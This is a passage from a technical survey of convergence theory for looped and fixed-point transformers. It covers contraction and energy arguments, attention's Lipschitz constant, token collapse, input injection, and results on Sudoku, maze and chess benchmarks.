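Mathur and colleagues apply the residual bound to their attention loop and extend it to the output. If the rest of the model stretches distances by at most a factor L, the output lies within L × r/(1 − c) of the output at the fixed point. Damping doesn't tighten this bound, although they say it does. A step size of η multiplies both the measured change r and 1 − c by η, so the quotient stays the same.

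### Global and local guarantees

Banach's theorem guarantees convergence from every starting state in a set, but it requires the contraction inequality to hold for every pair of states in that set. Often we can check only the spectral radius of the Jacobian at a fixed point that a run has already found. A value below 1 guarantees convergence only from starting states in some neighbourhood of that point, of unknown size.

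The spectral radius also can't replace c in the error bounds. For example, an update could multiply a state of two numbers by the matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5). Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so every run converges to (0, 0). The state (20, 1) becomes (20, 0.5), so its residual is 0.5. With 0.5 in place of c, the formula would put the fixed point within 1 of (20, 1), but the actual distance is about 20.

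The same matrix takes the state (0, 1) to a length of about 10 on the first pass, and the state needs eight passes to become shorter than it was at the start. This growth is harmless in a linear update. In a transformer, a temporary tenfold growth can carry the state out of the region where the Jacobian at the fixed point describes the update, so the basin of attraction can be very small even when the spectral radius is well below 1.

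### Why a transformer block is not a contraction

In a pre-norm block, the residual connection alone breaks the inequality. Normalization gives every sublayer an input of standard size, so with fixed weights the sublayers can add at most some fixed length C to the state in one pass. A state of length s and the state twice as long in the same direction are s apart before the pass and at least s − 2C apart after it. When s is 200C, the distance shrinks by at most one per cent, and this limit gets smaller as s grows. So no single c below 1 satisfies the inequality for all states.

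Post-norm avoids this problem because its output has a fixed size. Whether the update contracts then depends on the sublayers. The feed-forward sublayer has a finite Lipschitz constant, which is at most the product of the largest stretching factors of its weight matrices if the activation function has slope at most 1. Ordinary training does not force that product below 1.

Attention is worse. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs can be arbitrarily large. Their argument is easiest to follow when each token is a single number. A token with the value 0 has a score of 0 with every token, so it attends to all of them equally and its output is their average. If its value moves slightly, its attention tilts towards one side. Its output then changes at the rate

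a × V + 1/N,

where a is the product of the query and key weights, V is the variance of the tokens' values and N is their number. The variance has no upper limit. With a = 1 and three tokens at 0, s and −s, the rate is 1 for s = 1, about 67 for s = 10 and about 6,667 for s = 100. Kim and colleagues suggest that this can also cause training instability when some inputs are near zero and others are large.

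Limiting the size of the inputs makes the Lipschitz constant finite, as Kim and colleagues point out, but the constant then depends on the limit. Two reviews, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) and *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026), collect explicit bounds on the constant for inputs inside a ball. One improves on an earlier bound by a factor of about √n for n tokens. Even so, the bounds on the constant grow with the length of the text and the size of the inputs.

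A finite constant is also a long way from a constant below 1. Vuckovic, Baratin and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *A Mathematical Theory of Attention*, gave one of the early bounds for tokens in a bounded set. It is

d × K × 2(G₁ + G₂)D/ε,

where d is the width of the token vectors, K is the Lipschitz constant of the map from keys to values, and D is the diameter of the set. The other symbols refer to the exponential of the attention score: ε is its smallest value, and G₁ and G₂ are its largest slopes in the query and in the key. If each token is one number between −1 and 1, the score is the product of query and key, and K = 1, the bound is 8e², or about 59. It falls below 1 only if the tokens stay within about ±0.32. For vectors of 768 numbers normalized in the usual way, with query and key matrices that change nothing, it exceeds 10²⁴. The true constant may be far smaller, but a bound of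 this size can't prove a contraction.

Kim and colleagues also designed a replacement, L2 attention, which scores a query and a key by the squared distance between them and uses the same matrix for both. It has a finite Lipschitz constant on all inputs, but their bound on that constant, for ordinary Euclidean distance, grows like √N log N for a text of N tokens. For one head of width 64 with weight matrices of norm 1 and a text of 1,024 tokens, the bound is about 75. Dividing the sublayer's output by anything more than that makes it a certified contraction but leaves it very little influence on the state.

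### A claim of provable convergence, tested

Mathur, Doan and colleagues (2025) claim much more for attention in *Change of Thought*. Their layer runs an early version of the attention loop described above, computing the values once from the layer's input and recomputing queries and keys from the evolving state. They cite Vuckovic and colleagues' result that attention is contractive in the Wasserstein-1 distance, which measures how far one set of token vectors has to move to become another. They conclude that the iteration provably converges, though a footnote excludes causal attention, in which tokens attend only to earlier tokens.

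The cited theorem does not support the conclusion. Vuckovic and colleagues call the Lipschitz constant a "contraction coefficient" even when it is 1 or more. Their only statement about convergence is that a repeated transformer has a unique fixed point if this coefficient is below 1. They add that this point would be the same for every input, because the loop they consider has no input injection. *On the Regularity of Attention* (Vuckovic, Baratin and Tachet des Combes, 2021), the later version of their work, also gives a constant below 1 as a sufficient condition for a fixed point.

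A two-token example shows that the conclusion is false as well as unsupported. Let each token's state be one number, let the query and key weights both be 1, and let the two fixed values be 2 and −2. If the state is (z, −z), one pass of the update from *Change of Thought* gives (z′, −z′) with z′ = 2 tanh(z²). Repeating the update takes z to 0 if it starts at 0.5, but to about 2 if it starts at 0.6. A contraction has only one fixed point, so this update is not a contraction, even though its numbers are small and it has no causal mask.

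Mathur and colleagues (2026) claim only a local contraction, near a fixed point, provided that the query, key and output matrices have limited norms and the softmax temperature is not too low. Their proof sketch estimates the Lipschitz constant as the product of the three norms divided by the product of √d and the temperature, where d is the width of a head. This estimate omits the values, although the attention update is proportional to them. Doubling the values therefore doubles the update's slope everywhere but leaves the estimate unchanged. In their experiments, nearly every token converges when spectral normalization is on, so the trained layers may well contract around the states they visit, but the proof does not establish this.

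### Building the guarantee into the update

Ezra Winston and Zico Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, designed an update that has a unique fixed point whatever training does to it. It has the form z ← σ(Wz + Ux + b), where σ is an activation function with a slope between 0 and 1, such as tanh or the rectifier max(0, ·). They require a number m above 0 such that

Δᵀ(I − W)Δ ≥ m‖Δ‖²

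for every vector Δ. When the state is one number, this means w ≤ 1 − m. The network with w = −2 therefore qualifies and the one with w = 2 does not. A contraction argument would need w between −1 and 1, so Winston and Kolter's condition is much wider on one side. It limits how strongly a difference between two states can reinforce itself, and it puts no limit on how strongly the difference can reverse.

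To prove that the fixed point is unique, suppose z and z′ are both fixed points, and let Δ be their difference. Because the slope of σ lies between 0 and 1, the square of each entry of Δ is at most that entry times the corresponding entry of WΔ. Summing over the entries gives ‖Δ‖² ≤ ΔᵀWΔ, or Δᵀ(I − W)Δ ≤ 0. By the condition, the left side is at least m‖Δ‖², so Δ must be 0.

Plain iteration can still cycle, as it does when w = −2, so convergence is guaranteed only with a suitable solver. Winston and Kolter's simplest solver takes only a fraction α of the step inside the activation function. It converges whenever α < 2m/L², where L is the largest factor by which I − W stretches a vector. For w = −2, both m and L are 3, so the limit is again 2/3.

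Winston and Kolter ensure that trained models satisfy the condition by writing W as (1 − m)I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ and training A and B, since every choice of A and B gives a valid W. But convergence can be slow. With the best α, each pass is guaranteed to multiply the error by at most √(1 − m²/L²). For m = 0.1 and L = 3, cutting the error a thousandfold could take up to about 12,400 passes.

This design excludes ordinary attention because W is a fixed matrix, whereas attention mixes tokens with weights that depend on the state. It also forbids the kind of slope in Kim and colleagues' example, where a token's small displacement reinforces itself at a rate that grows with the variance when a is positive. Winston and Kolter tested their networks on small image-classification benchmarks, and their theorem does not cover transformers.

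#### Scaling down the residual stream

FPRM, the model in *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, keeps attention and the pre-norm block. Each sublayer multiplies the running state by α₁ before it adds its own output times β₁. After a full pass through 2L sublayers, the loop multiplies the state by α₂ and adds the input times β₂. Both α's are at least 0 and below 1, and the β's follow from them:

β₂ = 1 − α₂α₁²ᴸ and β₁ = β₂(1 − α₁)/(1 − α₁²ᴸ).

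The first theorem assumes that each sublayer's output has length at most some number C, which pre-norm ensures for fixed weights. The formulas for the β's then make the bound on the next state a weighted average. With ρ = α₂α₁²ᴸ,

‖next state‖ ≤ ρ‖state‖ + (1 − ρ)(‖x‖ + α₂C).

A state larger than ‖x‖ + α₂C therefore shrinks, and a smaller one can't grow past that limit. Trained models keep this guarantee as long as the α's stay below 1 and the β's obey the formulas. It rules out runaway growth but not cycles, which are also bounded. By Brouwer's theorem, it implies that a fixed point exists, because the update maps a ball into itself.

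The second theorem gives a condition for convergence. Let λ be the Lipschitz constant of the whole block, from input state to output state. The injected input is the same for any two states, so it cancels when their updates are subtracted, and one full pass has Lipschitz constant α₂λ. If α₂λ is below 1, Banach's theorem guarantees convergence, and the residual after i passes is at most (α₂λ)ⁱ times the first residual.

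The assumption fails in trained models, at least on some inputs. Movahedi and colleagues write that the contraction factor is not guaranteed in practice, and they see runs that oscillate in a small region without converging. A contraction cannot do this, so α₂λ must be 1 or more for those inputs. They don't force α₂ low enough to meet the condition because, they argue, an excessively contractive update severely limits what the model can express. Instead, they make α₁ and α₂ learnable and start α₂ at a small value, which improved performance. After training, the values had spread out around a median close to the starting point. They use damping to handle the remaining oscillations, but its convergence theorem is local.

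#### Moving the state onto a sphere

SFPRM removes the β formulas by keeping each token's vector on the unit sphere, so its norm cannot grow. Before each pass, it moves each token's vector a fraction λ of the way along the shortest arc towards its input vector, then applies the transformer block. (Here λ is an injection strength, not an eigenvalue or Lipschitz constant.) *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* proves three results about this loop.

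The existence theorem assumes only that the block is continuous and that its output for a token is never exactly opposite to that token's input vector. Continuity alone isn't enough, since turning a circle by ten degrees is continuous and moves every point. Injection confines the states that enter the block. With λ = 0.47, for example, no token can be more than about 95° from its input. Unlike the whole sphere, this region can be flattened into a ball, so Brouwer's theorem gives a fixed point. The proof needs no Lipschitz constant, so this guarantee requires much less than Banach's. However, the condition about opposite vectors is difficult to check for a trained block, because it must hold for every state in the region, not only those that runs visit.

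The local theorem is the spherical version of the damping result for FPRM, with the same condition on the eigenvalues and the same limit on the step size. Its guarantee holds for a fixed step size, but the model uses a heuristic, the patience rule, to find one.

By the global theorem, each input has a threshold λ₀ below 1. For any λ above it, the loop has a single fixed point, and undamped iteration reaches it from every start that is not exactly opposite the input. In the proof, strong injection brings every admissible state into a small ball around the input on the first pass, and the update is a contraction inside that ball. This first step is necessary because injection can push states apart near the point opposite the input. With λ = 0.5, two states 1° apart on either side of that point travel along different arcs and end up 179.5° apart.

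The paper tests this theorem directly on a Sudoku model that had learned λ = 0.47. The test changed λ in the trained model and ran the undamped loop for 400 passes on 32 puzzles, from eight starts each. For λ above 0.8, the eight runs on each puzzle all ended at the same state, as the theorem predicts. At the learned value, the loop reached an attracting fixed point on 91% of the puzzles. On the puzzle whose trajectories the paper plots, the loop did not converge at λ = 0.1, and above 0.7 it settled on the wrong answer mentioned earlier.

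So the trained model works outside the range where the global theorem holds, and it depends on damping. When the experimenters switched damping off, between 37% and 100% of examples never reached the halting threshold, depending on the model and the task. The test that raised λ used a model trained at λ = 0.47, so it leaves open whether a model trained with strong injection from the start could learn to place the right answer at its single fixed point.

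### Updates that lower an energy

An energy is a function that assigns a number to every state. If every pass lowers the energy except at fixed points, the updates can't return to a state they have left, because that state's energy would have to be lower than itself. This rules out cycles of any length, even if the updates don't bring states closer together.

The oldest example is the Hopfield network, whose units take the values −1 and +1. Updating a unit sets it to the sign of a weighted sum of the others. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) gives the standard condition that the connections are symmetric, meaning that unit i influences unit j as strongly as j influences i. The network then has the global energy −½sᵀWs − sᵀb, where s is the vector of unit values, W holds the connection weights and b holds the biases.

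An energy function alone does not guarantee convergence, because the updates must also lower the energy. Suppose two units with no biases are joined by a weight of 1 and start in the state (+1, −1). If only the first unit updates, it takes the second's value, and the network settles at (−1, −1) as the energy falls from 1 to −1. If both update at once, they swap values forever and the energy stays at 1.

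The one-number network with w = −2 fails in the same way. Its fixed point is the minimum of the function z²/2 + ½ log cosh(2z), but a full pass jumps across the minimum, from 0.957 to −0.957, where the function has the same value.

#### Attention as descent

Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, connected this idea to transformers. Their modern Hopfield network stores vectors x₁, …, xₙ and updates a state ξ to the weighted average

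T(ξ) = Σ pᵢxᵢ, with p = softmax(β xᵢ·ξ).

This is attention with ξ as the query and the stored vectors as both keys and values. The number β is an inverse temperature: the higher it is, the more the weight concentrates on the best match. The energy is

E(ξ) = ½‖ξ‖² − (1/β) log Σ exp(β xᵢ·ξ).

Each update lowers it by at least half the squared residual:

E(T(ξ)) ≤ E(ξ) − ½‖T(ξ) − ξ‖².

The inequality holds because (1/β) log Σ exp(β xᵢ·ξ) is a convex function of ξ with gradient T(ξ). A convex function never falls below its tangent plane, so replacing this function by its tangent at the current state gives an upper bound on the energy. The bound is a quadratic that equals the energy at the current state and is smallest at T(ξ). Evaluating it at T(ξ) gives the inequality.

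The inequality holds for any β and any stored vectors, even if the update is not a contraction. It also implies that if the energy starts h above its minimum, at most 2h/ε² passes can have a residual above ε, so a loop that runs until the residual is at most ε always ends.

The one-number network with w = 2 and x = 0 is a modern Hopfield network that stores the numbers 1 and −1 with β = 2, which makes the update tanh(2ξ). Its energy is −0.347 at the repelling fixed point 0 and −0.510 at the two attractors, near ±0.957. For the run that starts at 0.01, the inequality allows up to 32 passes with a residual above 0.1, but the actual run has four.

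Descent does not determine which minimum a run reaches. A memory network is designed to have several minima, since each attractor is a stored item and the starting state selects one. If β is 1 or less in the same example, the only fixed point is 0, the plain average of the two stored numbers, so the network converges from every starting state but cannot retrieve either number.

A reasoning model with many attractors has many points where it can settle on a wrong answer. Lam (2026), in *Energy-Entropy Regularization*, tried to steer the state of a small looped transformer with the gradient of a similar attention energy, but the state became trapped in minima that did not correspond to the right output. Lam then moved the energy terms out of the loop and into the training loss.

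#### From one query to a whole block

Ramsauer and colleagues' result covers a single query that settles while the stored vectors stay fixed. In a looped transformer all the tokens change together, and each acts as a query and a key at once. Benjamin Hoover and colleagues (2023) dealt with this in *Energy Transformer*. They define one energy for the whole set of tokens. One part of it adds up a log-sum-exp term for each token's attention, and another part, which acts on each token separately, takes the place of the feed-forward sublayer. The block then moves the state x a small distance in the direction that lowers this energy with respect to the normalized tokens g:

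x ← x − α ∂E/∂g.

To first order, the energy does not increase, even though it depends on g while the block changes x. This is because the derivative of the normalization step is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. The first-order change in energy is −α times the squared length of the gradient as measured by that matrix, so it is never positive. This holds for any weights training produces, because it follows from the form of the block. The argument is exact only for infinitely small steps, so a finite α has to be small enough for the first-order term to dominate.

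The symmetry affects what attention can do. Differentiating the attention energy with respect to one token gives two terms. The first is the usual message from the tokens it attends to, except that the query and key matrices determine the message's content, so there is no separate value matrix. The second, which standard attention lacks, adds an influence from every token that attends to this one.

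In a language model, this second term conflicts with causal attention. If a later token attends to an earlier one, the energy also makes the later token influence the earlier one. One fix is to let each token settle in turn while the earlier tokens stay fixed, but this gives up much of the parallelism that makes transformers fast to train. Hoover and colleagues tested their model on completing images and finding anomalies in graphs, where tokens have no causal order.

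### What each route gives up

Contraction has a price within attention itself, which one of Lam's theorems makes explicit. It concerns a loop that replaces its state by the output of one attention head applied to state plus input, with both confined to norm 1 and the norm of the value matrix at most ½. In its simplest case, the loop is a contraction if

(2‖W_Q‖‖W_K‖ + ‖S‖)‖W_V‖ < 1,

where W_Q, W_K and W_V are the query, key and value matrices and ‖S‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared attention weights. If every token attends equally to all the others, ‖S‖ is 1. If every token attends to exactly one other in a text of 1,000 tokens, ‖S‖ is about 32, and the norm of the value matrix has to be below about 0.03.

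The condition is therefore easier to meet when attention is blurred. Copying a particular earlier token needs sharp attention, and Lam trained a model of width 8 on this task with sequences of 1,000 tokens. The theorem does not cover that model, because the model's loop adds the attention output to the state instead of replacing the state with it. A contraction also limits how much a state can depend on many earlier passes, and a strong one can lose information about the input.

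Yet contraction is restrictive mainly because distances must shrink in a norm fixed in advance, even at states that a real run may never visit, rather than because it requires a single fixed point. In 1959 Czesław Bessaga proved a converse of Banach's theorem, showing that for any chosen c, an update with exactly one fixed point and no cycles is a contraction under some distance. The damped w = −2 network and a Sudoku loop that always ended at the one correct grid would both qualify. However, the distance may be bizarre and impossible to compute, so it gives no usable error bound.

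Similarly, any loop that always stops after finitely many passes has an energy that falls on every pass, namely the number of passes left. Nobody can compute that number without running the loop. The energies that people can write down for attention require tokens to influence each other symmetrically. This symmetry requirement, more than the requirement that the energy fall, rules out the unconstrained value matrix and one-way flow of information in ordinary language models.

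## Keeping the settled state dependent on the input

A loop that always converges is still useless if it settles to the same state for every input. The update z ← z/2 is a contraction, so Banach's theorem guarantees convergence, but the loop ends at 0 whatever the input was. A model that uses its input only as the starting state can also lose some or all of the information in it. Suppose the one-number network computes tanh(wz) on each pass, without adding x, and starts at z = x. With w = 0.5, every input ends at 0. With w = 2, the settled state keeps only the sign of the input.

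A transformer can also lose information if the tokens of a single input become copies of each other, since one vector must then represent a whole text or puzzle. Repeated attention pushes tokens toward becoming identical.

### Why repeated attention makes tokens alike

An attention head replaces each token with a weighted average, and averaging shrinks differences. For example, if two tokens are the numbers s and −s, and the query, key and value weights are all 1, one pass of attention with no residual connection turns s into s × tanh(s²). Starting from s = 1, the next five values are 0.76, 0.40, 0.063, 0.00024 and 0.000000000015. If the attention weights stayed fixed after the first pass, s would still be 0.26 after five passes. Once s is small, each pass roughly cubes it. The collapse speeds up because similar tokens get similar scores, which makes the next average more even.

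Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved that this happens in general. Let r measure how far the tokens are from being identical, by subtracting the best-fitting common vector from all of them and taking the size of what remains. A layer of pure attention with H heads turns r into at most c × r³, with

c = 4βH/√d,

where d is the length of a query and β bounds the size of the weight matrices. As r goes to 0, the matrix of token vectors approaches rank one, meaning that all its rows are the same. The bound forces this only if r starts below 1/√c, but in the experiments collapse was much more widespread.

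Real layers also have residual connections and feed-forward sublayers. Dong and colleagues show that with residual connections, there are infinitely many weight settings for which r never shrinks. This result is weak because the simplest such setting has value matrices of zero, so attention does nothing, and they leave a useful lower bound for other weights as an open problem. Feed-forward sublayers multiply c by their Lipschitz constant, which slows the collapse. Removing the residual connections from three trained language models, BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, made the tokens collapse quickly despite the feed-forward sublayers. The test put those sublayers at a disadvantage, since they had not been trained on such inputs.

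One of their experiments used an actual loop. They trained a single layer to move two points along opposite arcs of a circle, one short step at a time, until it predicted each step almost perfectly. Then they repeatedly fed the layer's output back in as its input. With attention alone, the two points drifted together, though the effect was barely visible at a width of 128. Adding a residual connection or a feed-forward sublayer stopped the drift or greatly slowed it.

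Dong and colleagues also conclude that layer normalization makes no difference. But they analyze a version that rescales each feature across all tokens, while a transformer rescales each token by its own size. In the two-token example, dividing each token by its own size restores the pair to 1 and −1 after every pass, so the pair never collapses.

Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, study a model that keeps both the residual connection and the normalization. Each token is a point on a sphere that moves continuously towards the attention-weighted average of all the tokens. The query, key and value matrices are the identity, and there is no feed-forward sublayer. In three or more dimensions, all tokens converge to one point from almost every starting arrangement, however sharp the attention is. They credit this theorem to earlier work.

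The reason is easiest to see when all tokens start in the same hemisphere, as random tokens do if there are at least as many dimensions as tokens. The token farthest from the hemisphere's centre moves towards an average of tokens that are no farther from the centre, so the largest distance never grows. This distance stops shrinking only when all tokens coincide. The argument works for any query and key matrices as long as the value matrix is the identity.

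The collapse can take extremely long. In simulations by Geshkovski and colleagues, tokens quickly form a few clusters, which then merge in pairs much more slowly. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) describes these clustered stages as long metastable states and shows that the choice of normalization changes the speed of contraction. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) proves that tokens under causal attention also collapse to a point when the value matrix is the identity, but reports that simulations seldom reach full collapse. A loop that halts on a small residual could easily stop during a metastable state and return several clusters.

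Clustering also shows up in a trained model with feed-forward sublayers. ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, so it is a looped transformer with a fixed number of passes. Geshkovski and colleagues ran it on one paragraph from Wikipedia and found that the tokens grew steadily more alike over its 24 layers, and became even more alike when they extended the loop to 48 passes.

Even after a complete collapse, the common vector can still depend on the input. *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) finds that the initial tokens determine where clusters form when the weights stay constant over time. But an identity value matrix is a very special case, because every point on the sphere is then a fixed point and the input can select any of them. If all tokens equal the same vector v, attention returns Vv whatever the attention weights,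 where V is the value matrix, so v stays where it is when V is the identity.

Now suppose V stretches one direction by 1.1 and leaves the others alone. The sum v + Vv tilts slightly towards that direction on each pass, and a vector that starts 45° away from it is within half a degree after 100 passes. Unless v starts at exactly 90° to the stretched direction, it settles into one of two states, pointing one way or the other along that direction, and the input determines only which one.

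### Without injection, the input only selects a basin

Without input injection, a loop's fixed points solve f(z) − z = 0, which has one equation for each number in the state. Such a system normally has isolated solutions. Labovich (2026) proves in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* that, for almost all weights, the Jacobian at a fixed point has no eigenvalue equal to 1, so a fixed point can't be part of a continuous line of them. If particular weights do produce such a line, a small change to the weights nearly always breaks it up. For almost all weights, the fixed points therefore form a countable set, which is finite if normalization keeps the state bounded. Because x does not appear in the equation, this set is the same for every input, and the input can only determine which basin the run starts in.

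The proof assumes that at every fixed point, small changes to the state and the weights together can move f(z) − z in any direction. Labovich verifies this for a linear layer whose tokens are linearly independent, which requires at least as many dimensions as tokens, and calls the result a heuristic for real transformers. Tokens that have collapsed onto each other are not linearly independent, so the check doesn't cover the riskiest case.

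A countable set may still be large enough. There are only finitely many completed Sudoku grids, and a loop could in principle have an attractor for each one. But training has to arrange the basins of attraction, and convergence shrinks the gradient it needs to do this. The derivative of the final state with respect to the starting state is the product of the Jacobians of all the passes. If the run converges to a fixed point where the Jacobian has spectral radius below 1, this product shrinks exponentially towards zero. In the w = 2 network, each pass near the fixed point 0.957 multiplies the derivative by about 0.17, so ten such passes reduce it by a factor of about fifty million. Any layers before the loop learn only through this derivative, so they learn less as the loop gets closer to convergence.

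Giving up on convergence doesn't fix the design. If the spectral radius is above 1, runs practically never reach the fixed point. If it is exactly 1, convergence is slow and the gradients of the weights can explode.

### With injection, the fixed point moves

Injection puts x into the equation, z∗ = f(z∗, x). The fixed points for any one input are normally still isolated, but they shift when the input changes. Labovich proves that if a run converges to a fixed point where the spectral radius is below 1, the derivative of the state with respect to the input converges to

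dz∗/dx = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂f/∂x.

This is the formula for the gradient of the weights with x in place of θ. In the network with w = 0.5 and x = 1, ∂f/∂x is 0.199 and J is 0.099, so the derivative is about 0.22. The product of Jacobians still shrinks to zero, but now this removes only the influence of the starting state, which is often arbitrary. The settled state still depends on the input because every pass adds it again.

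The theorem allows a nonzero derivative but does not guarantee one. It also does not show whether the response to a change in the input is large enough to be useful or so large that it is dangerous.

How the block mixes in the input affects whether it settles. Labovich compares two designs. External injection mixes the input into the state itself, so the mixture travels along the residual connection. Internal injection shows the mixture only to the sublayers and leaves the old state on the residual connection. For a state of one number, let w be the weight on the old state in the mixture and s the slope of the sublayer. One pass then has slope

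- w(1 + s) with external injection
- 1 + sw with internal injection

and the fixed point attracts if this lies between −1 and 1. With w = 0.5, external injection allows any s between −3 and 1. That includes 0, a sublayer that does nothing. Internal injection needs s between −4 and 0, so the sublayer must always push back against the untouched copy of the old state.

When w is above 1, external injection also needs the sublayer to counteract the expansion. In Labovich's experiments, no externally injected model without outer normalization solved any hard problem once the spectral radius of the corresponding matrix exceeded 1.1. Higher learning rates tended to increase the spectral radius.

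### What outer normalization adds

Labovich uses "outer normalization" to mean post-norm and similar steps, including a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small learned component that mixes the old state with the update. The derivative of the normalization is a factor in the Jacobian of the whole loop. If normalization shrinks a vector to a tenth of its length, it also divides small changes to that vector by ten, which can bring a spectral radius from above 1 to below 1.

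Labovich measured the spectral radius in Sudoku models and found it was between 0.89 and 0.97 at every state where a run had converged. That alone proves little, because runs rarely converge to points where it is above 1. A more informative test removed the derivative of the post-norm step from the calculation at the same states, and the spectral radius rose to between 4 and 2,130. These models clearly depend on normalization for their stability.

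Whether normalization makes more runs converge is less clear. Labovich tested five puzzles on each of four models per design, which differed in learning rate and number of layers:

| Injection | Normalization | Runs that converged |
|---|---|---|
| External | pre-norm | 16 of 20 |
| External | post-norm | 14 of 20 |
| Internal | pre-norm | 0 of 20 |
| Internal | post-norm | 10 of 20 |

Post-norm fixed internal injection but made no real difference to external injection. Models sometimes converged without reaching a useful answer. At the higher learning rate, the pre-norm models with external injection converged on eight of ten puzzles but solved none of the hard ones. The most accurate model on hard puzzles, at 37.1%, converged on only two of five. Five puzzles are too few to tell whether it converged on the ones it could solve.

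Clustering doesn't explain the stability of these models, which had injection and feed-forward sublayers. As the models settled, the average cosine similarity between tokens, which is 1 when all tokens point the same way, fell from 0.50–0.66 at the start to 0.12–0.36 at the fixed point. Labovich still expects clustering to matter in larger models, since the two-layer post-norm models mostly clustered more than the pre-norm ones.

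### Chess, Sudoku and prefix sums

The main experiments test whether running a loop longer lets it solve harder problems than it saw in training. Labovich trained one-layer models of about a million parameters with up to 30 passes through the loop and tested them with 500. An answer counts only if it is completely correct.

- In chess, the model finds the best move in puzzles from the website Lichess. It trains on puzzles rated below 1600, and the hard test uses ratings from 1600 to 2000.
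- In Sudoku, difficulty is the number of times a standard solver has to undo a guess. The hard test uses the most difficult fifth of the puzzles.
- For prefix sums, the model reads a string of bits and reports at each position whether the number of ones so far is odd. It trains on 32 bits, and the hard test has 512.

The table shows the percentage accuracy of the best version of each design on the hard problems, averaged over ten training runs. The stack has 15 layers and about twelve times as many parameters.

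| Task | No injection | Injection, no outer normalization | Injection and outer normalization | Fixed-depth stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 17.2 | 36.8 | 41.3 | 40.5 |
| Sudoku | 8.5 | 21.3 | 34.7 | 0.2 |
| Prefix sums | 0.0 | 95.6 | 99.9 | – |

The results fit the theory. Injection mattered far more than outer normalization on chess and prefix sums, while on Sudoku each added about 13 points. Picking the best version by its hard-test score inflates the results in every column, but not by enough to explain the gaps between injection and no injection. The best arrangement varied by task, with a GRU and external injection scoring highest on chess and post-norm with internal injection scoring highest on Sudoku. Many designs were also fragile. With post-norm, external injection and the highest learning rate, the average on hard prefix sums was 19.5% with a standard deviation of 40, which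 means that most runs failed and a few succeeded.

Prefix sums show the limits of selecting a basin most clearly. The best loop without injection solved 95% of new 32-bit problems and none of the 512-bit ones. Labovich's explanation is that a longer string means a larger state with a different set of fixed points, so basins learned at 32 bits don't help at 512. Sudoku and chess boards stay the same size, so some learned basins can carry over to harder problems. Labovich left the stack out of this comparison because 15 layers with a short attention window can't pass information along the whole string.

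Labovich describes the conditions as necessary but not sufficient. Models that lack them do worse, but models that meet them don't always succeed. The conditions are also local, so a run that starts from the actual input may never reach the fixed point's basin. I put less weight on the claim of necessity than on the warning about sufficiency, because the evidence for necessity comes from small models on three tasks.

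### Injection and settling in language models

To separate the effects of architecture from those of training, Blayney and colleagues looped randomly initialized 12-layer models, with and without injection, using the normalization layouts of several looped language models. Over five random seeds, every layout was unstable without injection. With injection, most were stable, but Ouro's was not. Ouro normalizes the state itself, so the combination Labovich recommends does not always produce a stable loop, at least before training.

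In models that don't normalize the state, injecting the input stabilizes the loop partly by making the old state fade a little on every pass. Ignoring the sublayers, one pass computes Az + Bx, where z is the state, x is the input, and A and B are matrices. Without injection, A is the identity, which has a spectral radius of exactly 1, so the old state never fades. These models inject the input by joining it to the state and multiplying the result by a random matrix, and A is the part of that matrix that acts on the state. If the entries of A have standard deviation σ and the state vectors have D numbers, its spectral radius is about σ√D for large D. Under the common Xavier initialization, σ is √(2/(3D)), which gives a spectral radius of about 0.82.

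This account doesn't cover plain addition, which leaves A as the identity, yet addition worked best for Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad. They varied how the first transformer's proposal enters the refining loop of their Attractor Models, and where that loop starts, in language models with 60 million parameters:

| Proposal enters the loop | Loop starts from | Tokens that converge | Average iterations | Perplexity |
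|---|---|---|---|---|
| only as the start | proposal | 12.4% | at the cap | 51.92 |
| joined to the state at every step | proposal | 88.6% | 11.2 | 36.81 |
| added at every step | proposal | 99.7% | 8.4 | 34.05 |
| added at every step | random noise | 78.9% | 13.6 | 41.26 |
| added at every step | zero | 71.3% | 14.8 | 43.87 |

They explain the first row by saying that, without repeated injection, the fixed point can become independent of the proposal. This is mathematically correct, but it does not fully explain why the loop failed to settle on most tokens, since a loop with one fixed point for all inputs could still converge on every token. Training may well be the cause, because the model's final state must depend on the text to predict the next word, and without injection that dependence fades as the loop converges.

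The comparison may also overstate the harm from removing injection. Implicit differentiation uses only the fixed-point equation, which does not include a proposal used only as the starting state. If the experiment kept the usual one-step gradient, the proposing transformer received no training signal through the loop, so the first row would reflect both the loss of injection and a mostly untrained transformer.

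The last two rows show that the starting state matters even with injection. If the block had a single fixed point and every token reached it, all three starting states would give the same output for the same weights. More than a fifth of the tokens failed to converge from noise or zero, which probably explains part of the worse perplexity. The models were also trained separately, so the rest could come from differences in what they learned.

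## Whether a settled state is a correct answer

Feeding the input into every pass lets a loop's settled state depend on the input, but it doesn't make that state correct. Only training makes fixed points correspond to correct answers. Puzzles are a good test of how well it does this, because each has a known solution and the residual shows separately whether the state has settled.

### The puzzles and the first solvers

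Three benchmarks supply most of the evidence.

- Sudoku-Extreme consists of very hard 9 × 9 Sudokus, each with a single solution. Models train on 1,000 puzzles, with about 1,000 relabelled or rearranged versions of each, and the test has 422,786 others. An answer counts only if all 81 cells are right.
- Maze-Hard asks for the shortest path through a 30 × 30 maze, with 1,000 mazes for training and 1,000 for testing.
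- ARC-AGI usually gives three pairs of coloured grids, before and after some transformation, and asks for the result of the same transformation on a new grid. A model gets two attempts. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder second edition.

ARC-AGI is the least useful of these for studying convergence because the solvers combine their outputs from many altered copies of a task before submitting two answers.

In 2025, HRM, a network by Wang and colleagues with a fast and a slow module, solved 55.0% of Sudoku-Extreme and 74.5% of Maze-Hard with 27 million parameters. TRM merges the two modules into one smaller network that still updates a fast and a slow state in turn. With 7 million parameters, it solved 74.7% and 85.3% of them.

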